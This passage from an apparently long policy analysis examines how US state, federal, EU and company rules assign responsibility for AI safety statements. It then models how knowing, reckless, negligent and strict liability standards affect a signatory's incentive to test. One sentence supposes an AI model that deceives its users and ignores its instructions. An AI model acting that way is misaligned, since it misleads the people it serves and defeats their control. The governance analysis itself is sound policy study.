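Fathom (2026), a group that has promoted IVOs and drafted model legislation for them, welcomed the bill as "the most complete federal framework yet" for independent verification. Supporters of such schemes argue that private assessors understand the technology better than legislators do, and that competition will make the assessors improve their methods.

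The main criticism is that IVOs may compete to please the developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually select and pay the bodies that certify them. Financial auditing has the same weakness. Enron, for example, paid the auditors who approved its accounts. The problem may be worse in AI because so few companies would qualify as very large developers. If an IVO has three clients and one leaves because the IVO is too strict, it loses perhaps a third of its income.

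The bill partly addresses this. Licence applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and regulations must cover conflicts of interest and sources of funding. For the annual compliance audit, the bill itself bans financial ties between the auditor and the developer, as well as fees that depend on the result. It has no equivalent bans for IVOs, though the regulations could add them. Nothing in the text stops a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report. A firm that earns all its fees from AI developers also seems unlikely to be fully independent of their industry.

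The threat of losing a licence should make IVOs less willing to please their clients, but the threat is less credible if there are only two or three IVOs, because revoking one licence might leave a major developer without an assessor. The bill's drafters evidently saw this danger, since the bill asks the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs and their independence.

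AI Frontiers would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay for it, so it has a financial reason to look, whereas an immune IVO pays nothing. This addresses the incentive problem well, but insurers have very little experience from which to price a rare AI disaster, and a large enough one could bankrupt them. Developers would also shop around for cheap cover, though an insurer that offered it after a poor assessment would be risking its own money.

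Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes taking the choice of assessor away from developers. Staff of a government-supervised industry body would examine them instead. The body would be modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, and funded by a levy on companies that supply computing power, so no single developer could threaten its budget. Thomas also suggests that developers' own safety officers might need a licence from this body before they could sign off on evaluations. The licence would give the signatory something personal to lose, which the FRONTIER Act does not, and a professional standing that did not depend entirely on the employer.

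### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September. Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) that the bill would make companies responsible for designing safe products. Developers would owe a "duty of care", and the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

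A duty of care resembles a negligence standard for the company. A developer that had not looked for dangers would struggle to prove it had taken reasonable steps, so the duty would discourage ignorance more than the FRONTIER Act's ban on knowing misstatements does. The duty would not necessarily make any individual responsible for the proof.

Stan (2026) explained in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could also block the release of an unsafe model, and that the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. If those experts did the testing, developers would have less influence over the results than they do when they pay an IVO.

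A coalition of advocacy groups pressed the Senate on the same point in a letter of 16 September, published by ARI (2026), that called for mandatory, independent audits against binding government standards. The FRONTIER Act makes the audits mandatory but lets each IVO propose its own tests and benchmarks, which the Under Secretary approves or rejects. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that a committee could take up the bill only after the November election.

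In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have outside evaluators assess developers periodically, and it uses a similar threshold of more than 50 people killed or injured or $1 billion in damage. According to *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware, the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as this did not affect their independence. This condition requires independence without providing a way to secure it, which is difficult because an evaluator can favour a paying client without either of them admitting it. Registration is also a weaker check than the FRONTIER Act's licence unless an evaluator can lose its registration for missing a danger.

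Other members of Congress want different rules. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October a House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The draft could coexist with immunity for IVOs and might make that immunity less harmful, because a developer that expected to pay for a disaster would have more reason to want an honest assessment. On 19 November three House members announced an outline for another bipartisan safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

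## AI laws and company rules in force: who signs and who answers

Congress has not passed any of these bills, so the rules for AI safety statements come from states, the European Union and the companies themselves. California already fines large developers for false statements about catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois will start doing so in January 2027. None of the three states requires anyone at the company to sign those statements. EU law does require a named person to sign for some AI systems, but the company takes responsibility.

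### California's SB 53

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

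The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. With each new model, the developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments it has made of the risks from using its models internally. The company makes all these statements, and no officer has to certify them.

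The law bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban does not include the word "knowingly", but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A statement must meet both conditions, so a company that sincerely believed something false is still liable if it had no good reason to believe it.

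In effect, this is a negligence standard. Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but the model can. If sensible tests missed the ability, the exception should apply. If the company ran no tests because the previous model had been harmless, the exception does not cover it, even if it believed its claim. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exception but bans only knowing falsehoods, so the exception matters much less there.

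Legislators added the exception in 2025 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Without the exception, the ban would have covered even mistakes made despite care.

The ban also applies to any statement by the developer on these subjects, including one that is literally true but misleading, so it should cover press releases as well as required reports. In California, an AI developer could now be fined for a statement like Boeing's claim in November 2018 that the MAX was as safe as any aircraft.

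The penalty is small, though. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Part of the ban also applies to smaller frontier developers, but SB 53 sets no fine for them.

SB 53 focuses more on what executives know than on what they sign. A large developer must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers and violations. It must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused in a report. At Boeing, a similar channel might have brought the ten-second simulator result to the managers who approved the redesign. But an employee would have had to believe that the result indicated a specific and substantial danger, and several of Boeing's engineers had convinced themselves that it didn't.

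*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. A personal certificate would fit that approach fairly well, since the state would know whom to question first.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first version banned falsehoods and misleading omissions in the required documents only if the developer made them "knowingly", according to the National Law Review. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces this with California's ban and its exception.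 This changes the standard from knowledge to something close to negligence, probably more to match California than to get tougher.

The amended Act requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement that lists three contact people. The main contact handles questions from officials, but none of the three certifies anything. If the statement contains false information, the company can be fined $1,000 for each day it fails to correct the error, whether or not anyone knew the information was false.

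The state could still require a signature later. The office that will run the RAISE Act, part of its Department of Financial Services, can prescribe the form of the disclosure and consider further reporting requirements. Under the department's cybersecurity rules, the top executive and the head of information security at most of the banks and insurers it regulates must already sign a statement each year that the company materially complied, or admit that it did not. It is arguable whether the Act lets the office require the same of AI developers.

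New York is also stricter about when the reporting period starts. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. New York gives them 72 hours from deciding that one has occurred, or from learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it has, so a developer with those facts cannot extend its deadline by putting off a conclusion.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first law in the country to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the same ban and exception to developers as California does, but it requires the audit report to carry "the signature of the lead auditor certifying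 the results of the audit".

The auditor certifies whether the company substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, which include following its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The more promising part of the audit is an assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have real authority. An auditor assessing Boeing's controls this way would have had good reason to ask for the survey on undue pressure.

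The ban on false statements applies to developers, not auditors. A lead auditor who signed a false report might therefore be more likely to be held liable under general fraud law or sued by a client for careless work.

Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 is much lighter than California's law. Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* explains that it protects employees who report catastrophic risks but, unlike California's law, does not require safety plans, model evaluations or public transparency reports, so a frontier developer has no safety statement to sign under it. The legislature also approved a pilot programme for independent verification organizations, which is in House Bill 5222 according to Fathom, a promoter of such organizations. The pilot is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a verifier's terms can stay out. An earlier plan in Senate Bill 5, described by the Connecticut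 General Assembly (2026), would have let the consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers.

The table compares these laws with the European rules and the White House accord described below.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Named person signs? | Standard for a false statement | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No | Close to negligence | Large developer, up to $1 million |
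| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | No | Close to negligence | Large developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois Act | Starts January 2027, audits in 2028 | Lead auditor only | Close to negligence for developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Connecticut pilot | Voluntary | No developer has to take part | None for developers that stay out | Nobody for staying out |
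| EU declaration for high-risk systems | Law passed, duties phased in | Yes | No fault required, but fault affects the fine | Provider |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | No | Intentional or negligent | Provider |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Executives signed the pledge | None | Nobody |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois fines and also states that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

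### The European Union's signed declaration

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring the kind of safety certificate an engineer signs. Before selling a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, the provider must draw up a declaration of conformity under Article 47. It states that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Under Annex V, the declaration must be signed and must give the signer's name and job, and the person or company they signed for.

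The same annex requires the declaration to state that it is issued "under the sole responsibility of the provider". The signatory is easy to identify, but the Act puts the responsibility on the company. The Act itself does not fine an employee who signs without reading the technical file, though national law might punish a forged or fraudulent document.

Article 47 improves on the American drug application form in one respect, because the provider must keep the declaration up to date. A company that finds a serious flaw in March cannot simply rely on what it honestly believed in January.

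A bad declaration could lead to two kinds of fine under Article 99. Breaching the provider's main duties, including the duty to draw up a declaration, can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Authorities don't have to prove that the company knew of the violation, but they must consider whether it was intentional or negligent when they set the fine.

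Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 or later. The delay matters less for frontier developers, because a general-purpose model is not itself a high-risk system and needs no declaration.

Different rules apply to the models. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" breaks those rules or supplies misleading information in response to a request. Negligence is therefore enough for a fine. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which could mean billions of euros for the largest companies. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

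Most leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. Companies that follow its safety chapter divide responsibility for severe risks among their senior people. The head of research or product might be responsible for the risks, while a chief risk officer monitors them. The person monitoring the risks must not also run the work that creates them. Boeing's certification staff had complained about this kind of overlap.

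For each model, the code also calls for a report that justifies the decision to go ahead and describes how the company made it, but it does not require any of these managers to sign the report personally. The Commission would know whom to ask about a bad decision, but it could fine only the company.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of safety control:

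1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else

As Mascellino describes them, none of these layers requires a named person to attest that a model is safe or that the controls work. The executives signed the accord, but it is a promise about the future, like most of what a doctor agrees to before running a drug trial. Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

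In December the companies each agreed to form their internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee by then.

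Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had reported any findings. The committee might then spend its first meeting reviewing compliance without an outside opinion.

Auditors have complained about the lack of rules for their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or give an auditor a task so narrow that it excludes the main risks. A second auditor's commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), calls in its headline for rules "for people like me" and warns in its summary that careless auditors could undercut careful ones.

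Both complaints come from people with something to sell. Desai's firm offers accredited AI assessments, so a rule requiring accreditation would bring it work. But the problem she describes is real. It occurred in the fryer case, where Pentalpha obtained a reassuring letter by choosing what to show its attorney.

### What general law adds

A few older laws could hold an individual responsible for an AI safety statement, though this effect is mostly unintended. An executive who knowingly lied to the White House task force about having hired an auditor might be guilty under section 1001, even though the pledge is voluntary. An executive who sincerely repeated a subordinate's mistake would not be guilty.

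The chief executives of publicly traded developers, such as Alphabet and Meta, also sign a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate for the company's financial report every quarter. If the report describes the company's AI safety testing, the certificate covers that description too, as long as the facts would matter to investors. This gives the executive some reason to check the description. If the lawyers leave the testing out, the certificate doesn't cover it unless the omission makes the rest of the report misleading.

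Shareholders can sue directors under the corporate law of Delaware, where many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated. Directors breach their duty if they make no real effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's most important risks, or consciously ignore the warnings it produces. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors on this basis, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

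The accord's board committee would at first make a claim like that harder to bring, because having a committee is evidence of effort. But once an auditor reports a serious failure to the committee, the directors can no longer say they weren't told. The legal test requires bad faith, so directors who read the report and responded badly but honestly would probably not be liable.

### Who approves a release inside the companies

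The companies' frameworks come closer than American law to naming a responsible person. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, received a report arguing either that a model was unlikely to have reached a dangerous level of ability or that the safeguards were strong enough for one that had. They then made the final decision. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

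The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone they designate. An internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. By approving, the decision-maker judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

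Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific about who decides. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the 2025 versions require an "appropriate corporate governance body" to find the safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptable) adequate before general release. The framework mentions several internal councils that might do this, but it doesn't require any individual to decide.

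These approvals are judgements about safety, so they cover more than the Illinois auditor's signature does. A person who gives one carelessly risks their job and reputation, but not a fine. The company does risk a fine, because SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If a framework requires the chief executive to read a safeguards report before approving each release, and the chief executive approves a release without reading the report, California could fine the company up to $1 million.

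This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer takes on a legal duty if it promises that its chief executive will read the full test results, but promising review by "an appropriate body" commits it to very little. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legislators could avoid rewarding vagueness by requiring every framework to state the job title of the person who approves a release and which documents that person must read.

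Even without a certificate or any personal penalty, internal approval could still stop a model's release, most easily when the release would also be bad for business. A model that deceives its users and ignores its instructions is a poor product, so a company has its own reasons to hold it back. A model that served customers very well but was also good at helping people make weapons would be a harder test of the procedure.

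## How each knowledge standard changes the decision to test

Before signing a certificate, a signatory usually has some choice about how closely to examine the system. The knowledge standard affects that choice because it decides whether the law can punish her for a flaw she never found. A small model with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that:

- The system has a 10% chance of a serious flaw.
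- A test costs the signatory 1, in effort and in blame for the delay, and finds any flaw.
- Signing is worth 20 to her. If she refuses to sign, she gets nothing.
- If she signs for a flawed system, the flaw comes to light half the time.
- If it comes to light and she is liable, the sanction costs her 100.

For now, assume that she cares only about her own gains and losses and judges each option by its average result.

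She won't sign for a flaw she knows about, because signing would bring her 20 and an average sanction of 50. If she tests, she therefore signs only when the test finds nothing, which happens nine times in ten:

0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17

Testing yields 17 under every standard, because a signatory with a perfect test never signs for a flawed system. The yield from signing untested depends on the standard:

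| Standard | Sign untested | Test first | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | 20 | 17 | Sign untested |
| Reckless, if she is aware of the 10% risk | 15 | 17 | Test |
| Reckless, if the risk never occurs to her | 20 | 17 | Sign untested |
| Negligent | 15 | 17 | Test |
| Strict | 15 | 17 | Test |

### Knowing: ignorance pays

Under the knowing standard, a signatory who hasn't tested the system doesn't know of any flaw, so she keeps her 20 whatever happens later. Testing would leave her 3 worse off.

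Of that 3, 1 is the cost of the test and 2 is the expected loss of the signature's value if the test found something (0.1 × 20). Even if her company paid for the test, she would get 18 by using it and would still do better by signing without it. Cheaper tests therefore don't remove the reward for ignorance, but cheap repairs would help because she could fix the problem and then sign.

Now suppose an engineer warns her of a problem that raises the chance of a flaw to 60%. Testing becomes much less attractive, because it will probably stop her from signing:

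0.4 × 20 − 1 = 7

If liability requires actual knowledge, signing without testing still has a payoff of 20. The warning has raised the advantage of not testing from 3 to 13, so this standard discourages testing most when a flaw is most likely.

Wilful blindness is supposed to prevent this, and a 60% chance may well be high enough for it to apply. Suppose prosecutors can prove wilful blindness in half the cases in which a flaw comes to light. Signing untested then yields:

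20 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 5

Testing yields 7, so she tests. If prosecutors could prove wilful blindness in fewer than about 43% of those cases, she would go back to signing without testing. The wilful blindness doctrine also doesn't apply to the original 10% risk, which is too small to count as a high probability.

### Reckless: avoiding the warning

Under the reckless standard, a signatory who is aware of the 10% risk and signs anyway is liable if the flaw comes to light:

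20 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 15

She does better by testing, assuming courts would call a one-in-ten risk substantial and unjustified. They probably would if the flaw could kill people and the test was cheap, but the *Model Penal Code* gives no percentage. If a court thought 10% too small, her figure would be 20 again.

A signatory who never thinks of the risk also gets 20. She can hardly plan this when she signs, since planning it would require her to think of the risk. But she can make it likely months earlier by deciding which reports she receives.

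Suppose she will sign for 100 systems, ten of them flawed. If she lets her staff send her warnings, they will warn her about ten systems, of which six are flawed. She tests those ten, for an average of 7 each, and signs for the other 90 untested, for 20 each:

(10 × 7 + 90 × 20) ÷ 100 = 18.7

If no warnings reach her and she never thinks about the risk, she gets 20 for each system, which is 1.3 more than if she listens to her staff. The same is true under the knowing standard when wilful blindness can be proved half the time.

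A signatory who already worries about the 10% risk has the opposite incentive. Without warnings, she has to test everything, which yields 17. With warnings, she can sign for the 90 systems that drew none without testing them, as long as courts accept that the remaining risk, four flaws in 90, is not substantial. The reckless standard therefore encourages worried signatories to ask for warnings and complacent ones to avoid them. The civil version of recklessness gives complacent signatories less reason to avoid warnings, because it also counts obvious risks they were unaware of, but many of the warnings they never received would have been about risks that were not obvious.

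### Negligent: being unaware no longer helps

Under the negligent standard, signing untested yields 15 whether or not she thought about the risk, as long as a careful signatory would have run the test. With these numbers she will test all 100 systems anyway, so she gains nothing by blocking her staff's warnings.

That proviso matters because a court might ask only whether signing was reasonable given what she knew, rather than whether she should have tested. It might then decide that signing was reasonable because she knew of nothing wrong, which would take her back to 20. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compared rules of both kinds. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises the results as showing that strict liability leads people to gather the right amount of information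 about the risks they create, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule.

Strict liability does well in that analysis because an injurer who pays for all the harm she causes gains from any information that is worth more than it costs. No court has to decide how much she should have investigated. But this result depends on the payment matching the harm, and a signatory's personal sanction may be far smaller than the harm from a dangerous system.

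Courts applying a negligence rule also have to decide which tests a careful person would pay for. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, suggests that the law should excuse a failure to foresee a risk only if the risk was too expensive to anticipate, so courts should count the cost of foresight along with the cost of precautions. On this approach, a signatory who missed a flaw has to show that looking for it would have cost too much, not just that it was unlikely. Ben-Shahar also observes that people have more reason to learn about improbable harms when they are liable for them.

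### How large the sanction must be

A negligence standard with a weak penalty doesn't make her test. If the sanction is 50 instead of 100, signing untested yields:

20 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 17.5

That beats 17, so ignorance pays again. To find the sanction S at which she is indifferent, set the two options equal:

20 − 0.05 × S = 17, so S = 60

The same steps give a general formula. Let B be the value of signing, c the cost of the test, q the chance of a flaw and d the chance that a signed flaw comes to light. She tests if

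(1 − q)B − c > B − qdS

which rearranges to

S > (B + c ÷ q) ÷ d

The required sanction is sensitive to each of these numbers:

| Change to the original example | Sanction needed to make her test |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Signing is worth 100 | 220 |
| The test costs 5 | 140 |
| The chance of a flaw is 1% | 240 |
| A signed flaw comes to light one time in ten | 300 |

The last three changes are all plausible for the worst dangers of frontier models, which may be rare, expensive to test for and slow to appear. If all three apply, the required sanction is 5,200, or 260 times what the signatory gains by signing. Few people could pay a fine that large relative to their rewards.

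A much smaller sanction is enough to stop her from lying. In the original example, she will refuse to sign if she knows of a flaw as long as the sanction exceeds 40, since half of 40 equals the 20 she would gain. With a sanction between 40 and 60, she would therefore act honestly if she knew of a flaw, but she prefers not to find out. Legislators who base the penalty on what would deter lying may set it too low to make her test.

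### Imperfect tests and mistaken courts

Real tests miss things. Suppose this one misses one flaw in five. It then finds a flaw in 8% of systems, and the signatory signs for the other 92%. In 2% of all cases she signs for a flaw that the test missed, and in 1% that flaw comes to light. Suppose also that courts wrongly blame 30% of the careful signatories in this position. Testing yields:

0.92 × 20 − 1 − 0.01 × 0.3 × 100 = 17.1

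Signing untested still yields 15 if courts always recognise carelessness, so these mistakes do not discourage her from testing. But if courts mistakenly let off more than 42% of careless signatories, signing untested would become the better choice.

The imperfect test has a stranger effect, which is that she prefers it to the perfect one under most of the standards:

| Standard | Perfect test | Test that misses one flaw in five |
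|---|---|---|
| Knowing | 17 | 17.4 |
| Negligent, courts never blame the careful | 17 | 17.4 |
| Negligent, courts blame 30% of the careful | 17 | 17.1 |
| Strict | 17 | 16.4 |

A weaker test lets her sign more often, and under the first three rules somebody else usually suffers the harm from what it misses. Only strict liability gives her a reason to want the better test. A court applying a negligence standard can correct this by asking whether she chose a good enough test, but it has to know which tests were available and how well they worked. The court may find that hard to establish when the AI system is unlike any before it.

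Fear of court errors can also make people too careful. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) gives an example in which an accident causes a loss of 100. Moderate care costs 3 and leaves a 10% chance of an accident, while high care costs 5 and leaves a 9% chance. Moderate care is better for society, because high care costs 2 more and reduces expected losses by only 1. But suppose courts mistake moderate care for no care a third of the time, and high care for no care only 5% of the time. Moderate care then costs the injurer 6.3 on average, including liability, and high care only 5.45, so the injurer chooses high care.

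For a signatory, the excess may be tests that serve mainly as evidence. Shavell gives the example of a doctor who listens carefully to a patient's heart but worries that a court will not believe it, and so orders an unnecessary electrocardiogram. Our signatory would pay up to 0.3 for a second test that found nothing new but convinced every court that she had been careful. This waste is small compared with the cost of releasing a dangerous system. It would be more serious if she replaced a thorough but informal examination with a poor test that left a better written record.

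### Refusing to sign

So far, the signatory has lost only the 20 by refusing to sign. In practice, she may also lose her job if she stops a release. Suppose she loses a further R whenever she refuses. Under the negligent standard, with a perfect test and a sanction of 100, testing then yields 17 − 0.1 × R, because she has to refuse one time in ten. Once R exceeds 20, she does better by signing without testing.

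If R is above 30, she will sign even if she knows of a flaw. If R is between 20 and 30, she would refuse if she found a flaw, so she avoids looking for one. Some of Boeing's certification staff worried about retaliation through pay and layoffs. A heavier penalty for false certificates is a poor answer to that worry, because it would make them test by frightening them more than their managers do. Protecting people who refuse to sign reduces R directly.

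A signatory may also refuse every certificate, including those for sound systems. Suppose signing is worth only 2 to her, because she earns most of her salary either way, and the only test available is the one that misses a fifth of flaws. Under the negligent standard, with courts blaming 30% of the careful, she can still make a small gain by testing and signing:

0.92 × 2 − 1 − 0.3 = 0.54

Under strict liability, she pays for every missed flaw that comes to light:

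0.92 × 2 − 1 − 1 = −0.16

She therefore declines the job, although she is the sort of signatory a legislator should want because she has little to gain from approving a bad system. The company could pay her more for each signature, but that would also give her more reason to sign. Strict liability rewards good testing, but it may drive away careful people when good tests don't exist.

### When disclosure duties discourage testing

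If a signatory cannot honestly sign a certificate after bad test results, her refusal reveals that something is wrong, so the certificate works like a duty to disclose those results. Economists have studied disclosure duties for sellers of risky products and found that they can lead to fewer tests.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if the law makes disclosure mandatory, a result they called a paradox. In their model, testing is free. If the law lets sellers keep quiet, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a bad result, so a seller gains by testing and publishing. If the law requires sellers to publish what they know, buyers can believe that a silent seller never tested.

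Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that testing is costly. When disclosure is voluntary, some firms don't test because it is too expensive, so buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm got bad results or never tested. Testing is then a fairly safe investment, because a firm can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. Mandatory disclosure removes the option to withhold, so fewer firms test.

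Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad results firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to discover more but lets them share only the good results. Bad results matter most for a safety certificate, so the case for letting companies withhold results looks weak. A withheld result could still lead to a repair, but only if the company chose to make one.

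Polinsky and Shavell found that ordinary negligence liability for manufacturing does not change this result. Firms take the legally required care and so avoid liability, which leaves them with the same reasons as before to hide, or avoid learning, bad news about the remaining risks. Under strict liability, the two disclosure regimes become equivalent. Buyers expect full compensation for any harm, so they don't need to know the risk, and firms have a reason to learn it because they will pay for the harm. The equivalence depends on victims receiving full compensation, which is unrealistic for a disaster that kills people or bankrupts the company.

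The trouble with mandatory disclosure arises when people must reveal what they know but don't have to find anything out. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a duty to disclose would not have this drawback if a government could perfectly control which risks firms investigate.

A duty to inquire does part of this job. Suppose the certificate must state that the signatory ran the test, so that skipping it makes her statement a knowing falsehood. Inspectors can catch her by asking for the test records, without waiting for a flaw to appear. If they check one certificate in ten and the sanction is 100, skipping the test yields at most:

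20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10

Checking just over 3% of certificates would be enough to make her test, under a standard that punishes only knowing falsehood.

But somebody has to specify the right test. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle manufacturers, who must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but need not test them with a heavier one or check how long the cables last. A duty to run one prescribed test does not encourage a signatory to look for anything else.

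### Monitoring inside the company

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) examines a related problem for companies. Monitoring employees deters some of them from breaking the law, but it also produces evidence about those who do. That evidence can be used against the company, because American companies answer for crimes by quite junior staff. A company can be liable even when the employee disobeyed express instructions (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997).

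Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's staff have a 10% chance of falsifying a safety record. Without monitoring, the government discovers the falsification 20% of the time, and the company's penalty is 100. Monitoring cuts the chance of falsification to 8% but leaves a trail that raises the chance of discovery to 50%. The company's expected penalties are:

- without monitoring: 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2
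- with monitoring: 0.08 × 0.50 × 100 = 4

Monitoring reduces wrongdoing but doubles the company's expected penalty. Raising the penalty to 200 gives the company even more reason not to monitor, because its expected penalty becomes 4 without monitoring and 8 with it. It would work better to cut the penalty to 40 for companies that monitor properly and report what they find. The expected penalty would then be 1.6 with monitoring and 2 without it, so the company would choose to monitor if doing so cost less than 0.4.

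Monitoring backfires in this way when it is much better at recording wrongdoing than at preventing it. The companies that suffered for disclosing weak accounting controls may have had this problem. If monitoring had cut the chance of falsification to 3%, the expected penalty would have fallen to 1.5 without any discount.

The problem affects signatories because a company decides much of what they see. A negligence standard may make an executive want thorough testing while the company's lawyers worry about the records that testing would create. Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties harsh enough to put a professional firm out of business might also discourage monitoring within the firm. If so, partners in an assessment firm that could lose its licence would have another reason not to re-examine one another's old reports.

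### What the model leaves out

Insurance can undo much of the sanction's effect. If an insurer pays 80 of the 100, the signatory bears only 20, well below the threshold of 60. Under the negligent standard, signing untested then yields 19, and she has no reason to test unless the insurer requires it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can make even free information worthless to the person who would gather it. If she learns that an activity is dangerous, she faces higher costs, whereas insurance bought in ignorance covers her in either case. They cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors had to pay liability claims themselves. Insurers can raise premiums after a claim, which restores some of the incentive. Prison and the loss of a licence have a more reliable effect because nobody can insure against them in the same way.

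The model also includes only the signatory's gains and losses. With a sanction of 100, she would pay at most 3 for a perfect test, the difference between 18 and 15. If a flawed system would do 1,000 of harm to other people, finding a flaw that occurs one time in ten would be worth about 100 to them. A test costing 50 would be well worth buying for the public's sake, but she would not buy it even if she carefully weighed her own interests. Ben-Shahar lists injurers' inability to pay for catastrophes among economists' reasons for regulating some dangers in advance instead of relying on liability.

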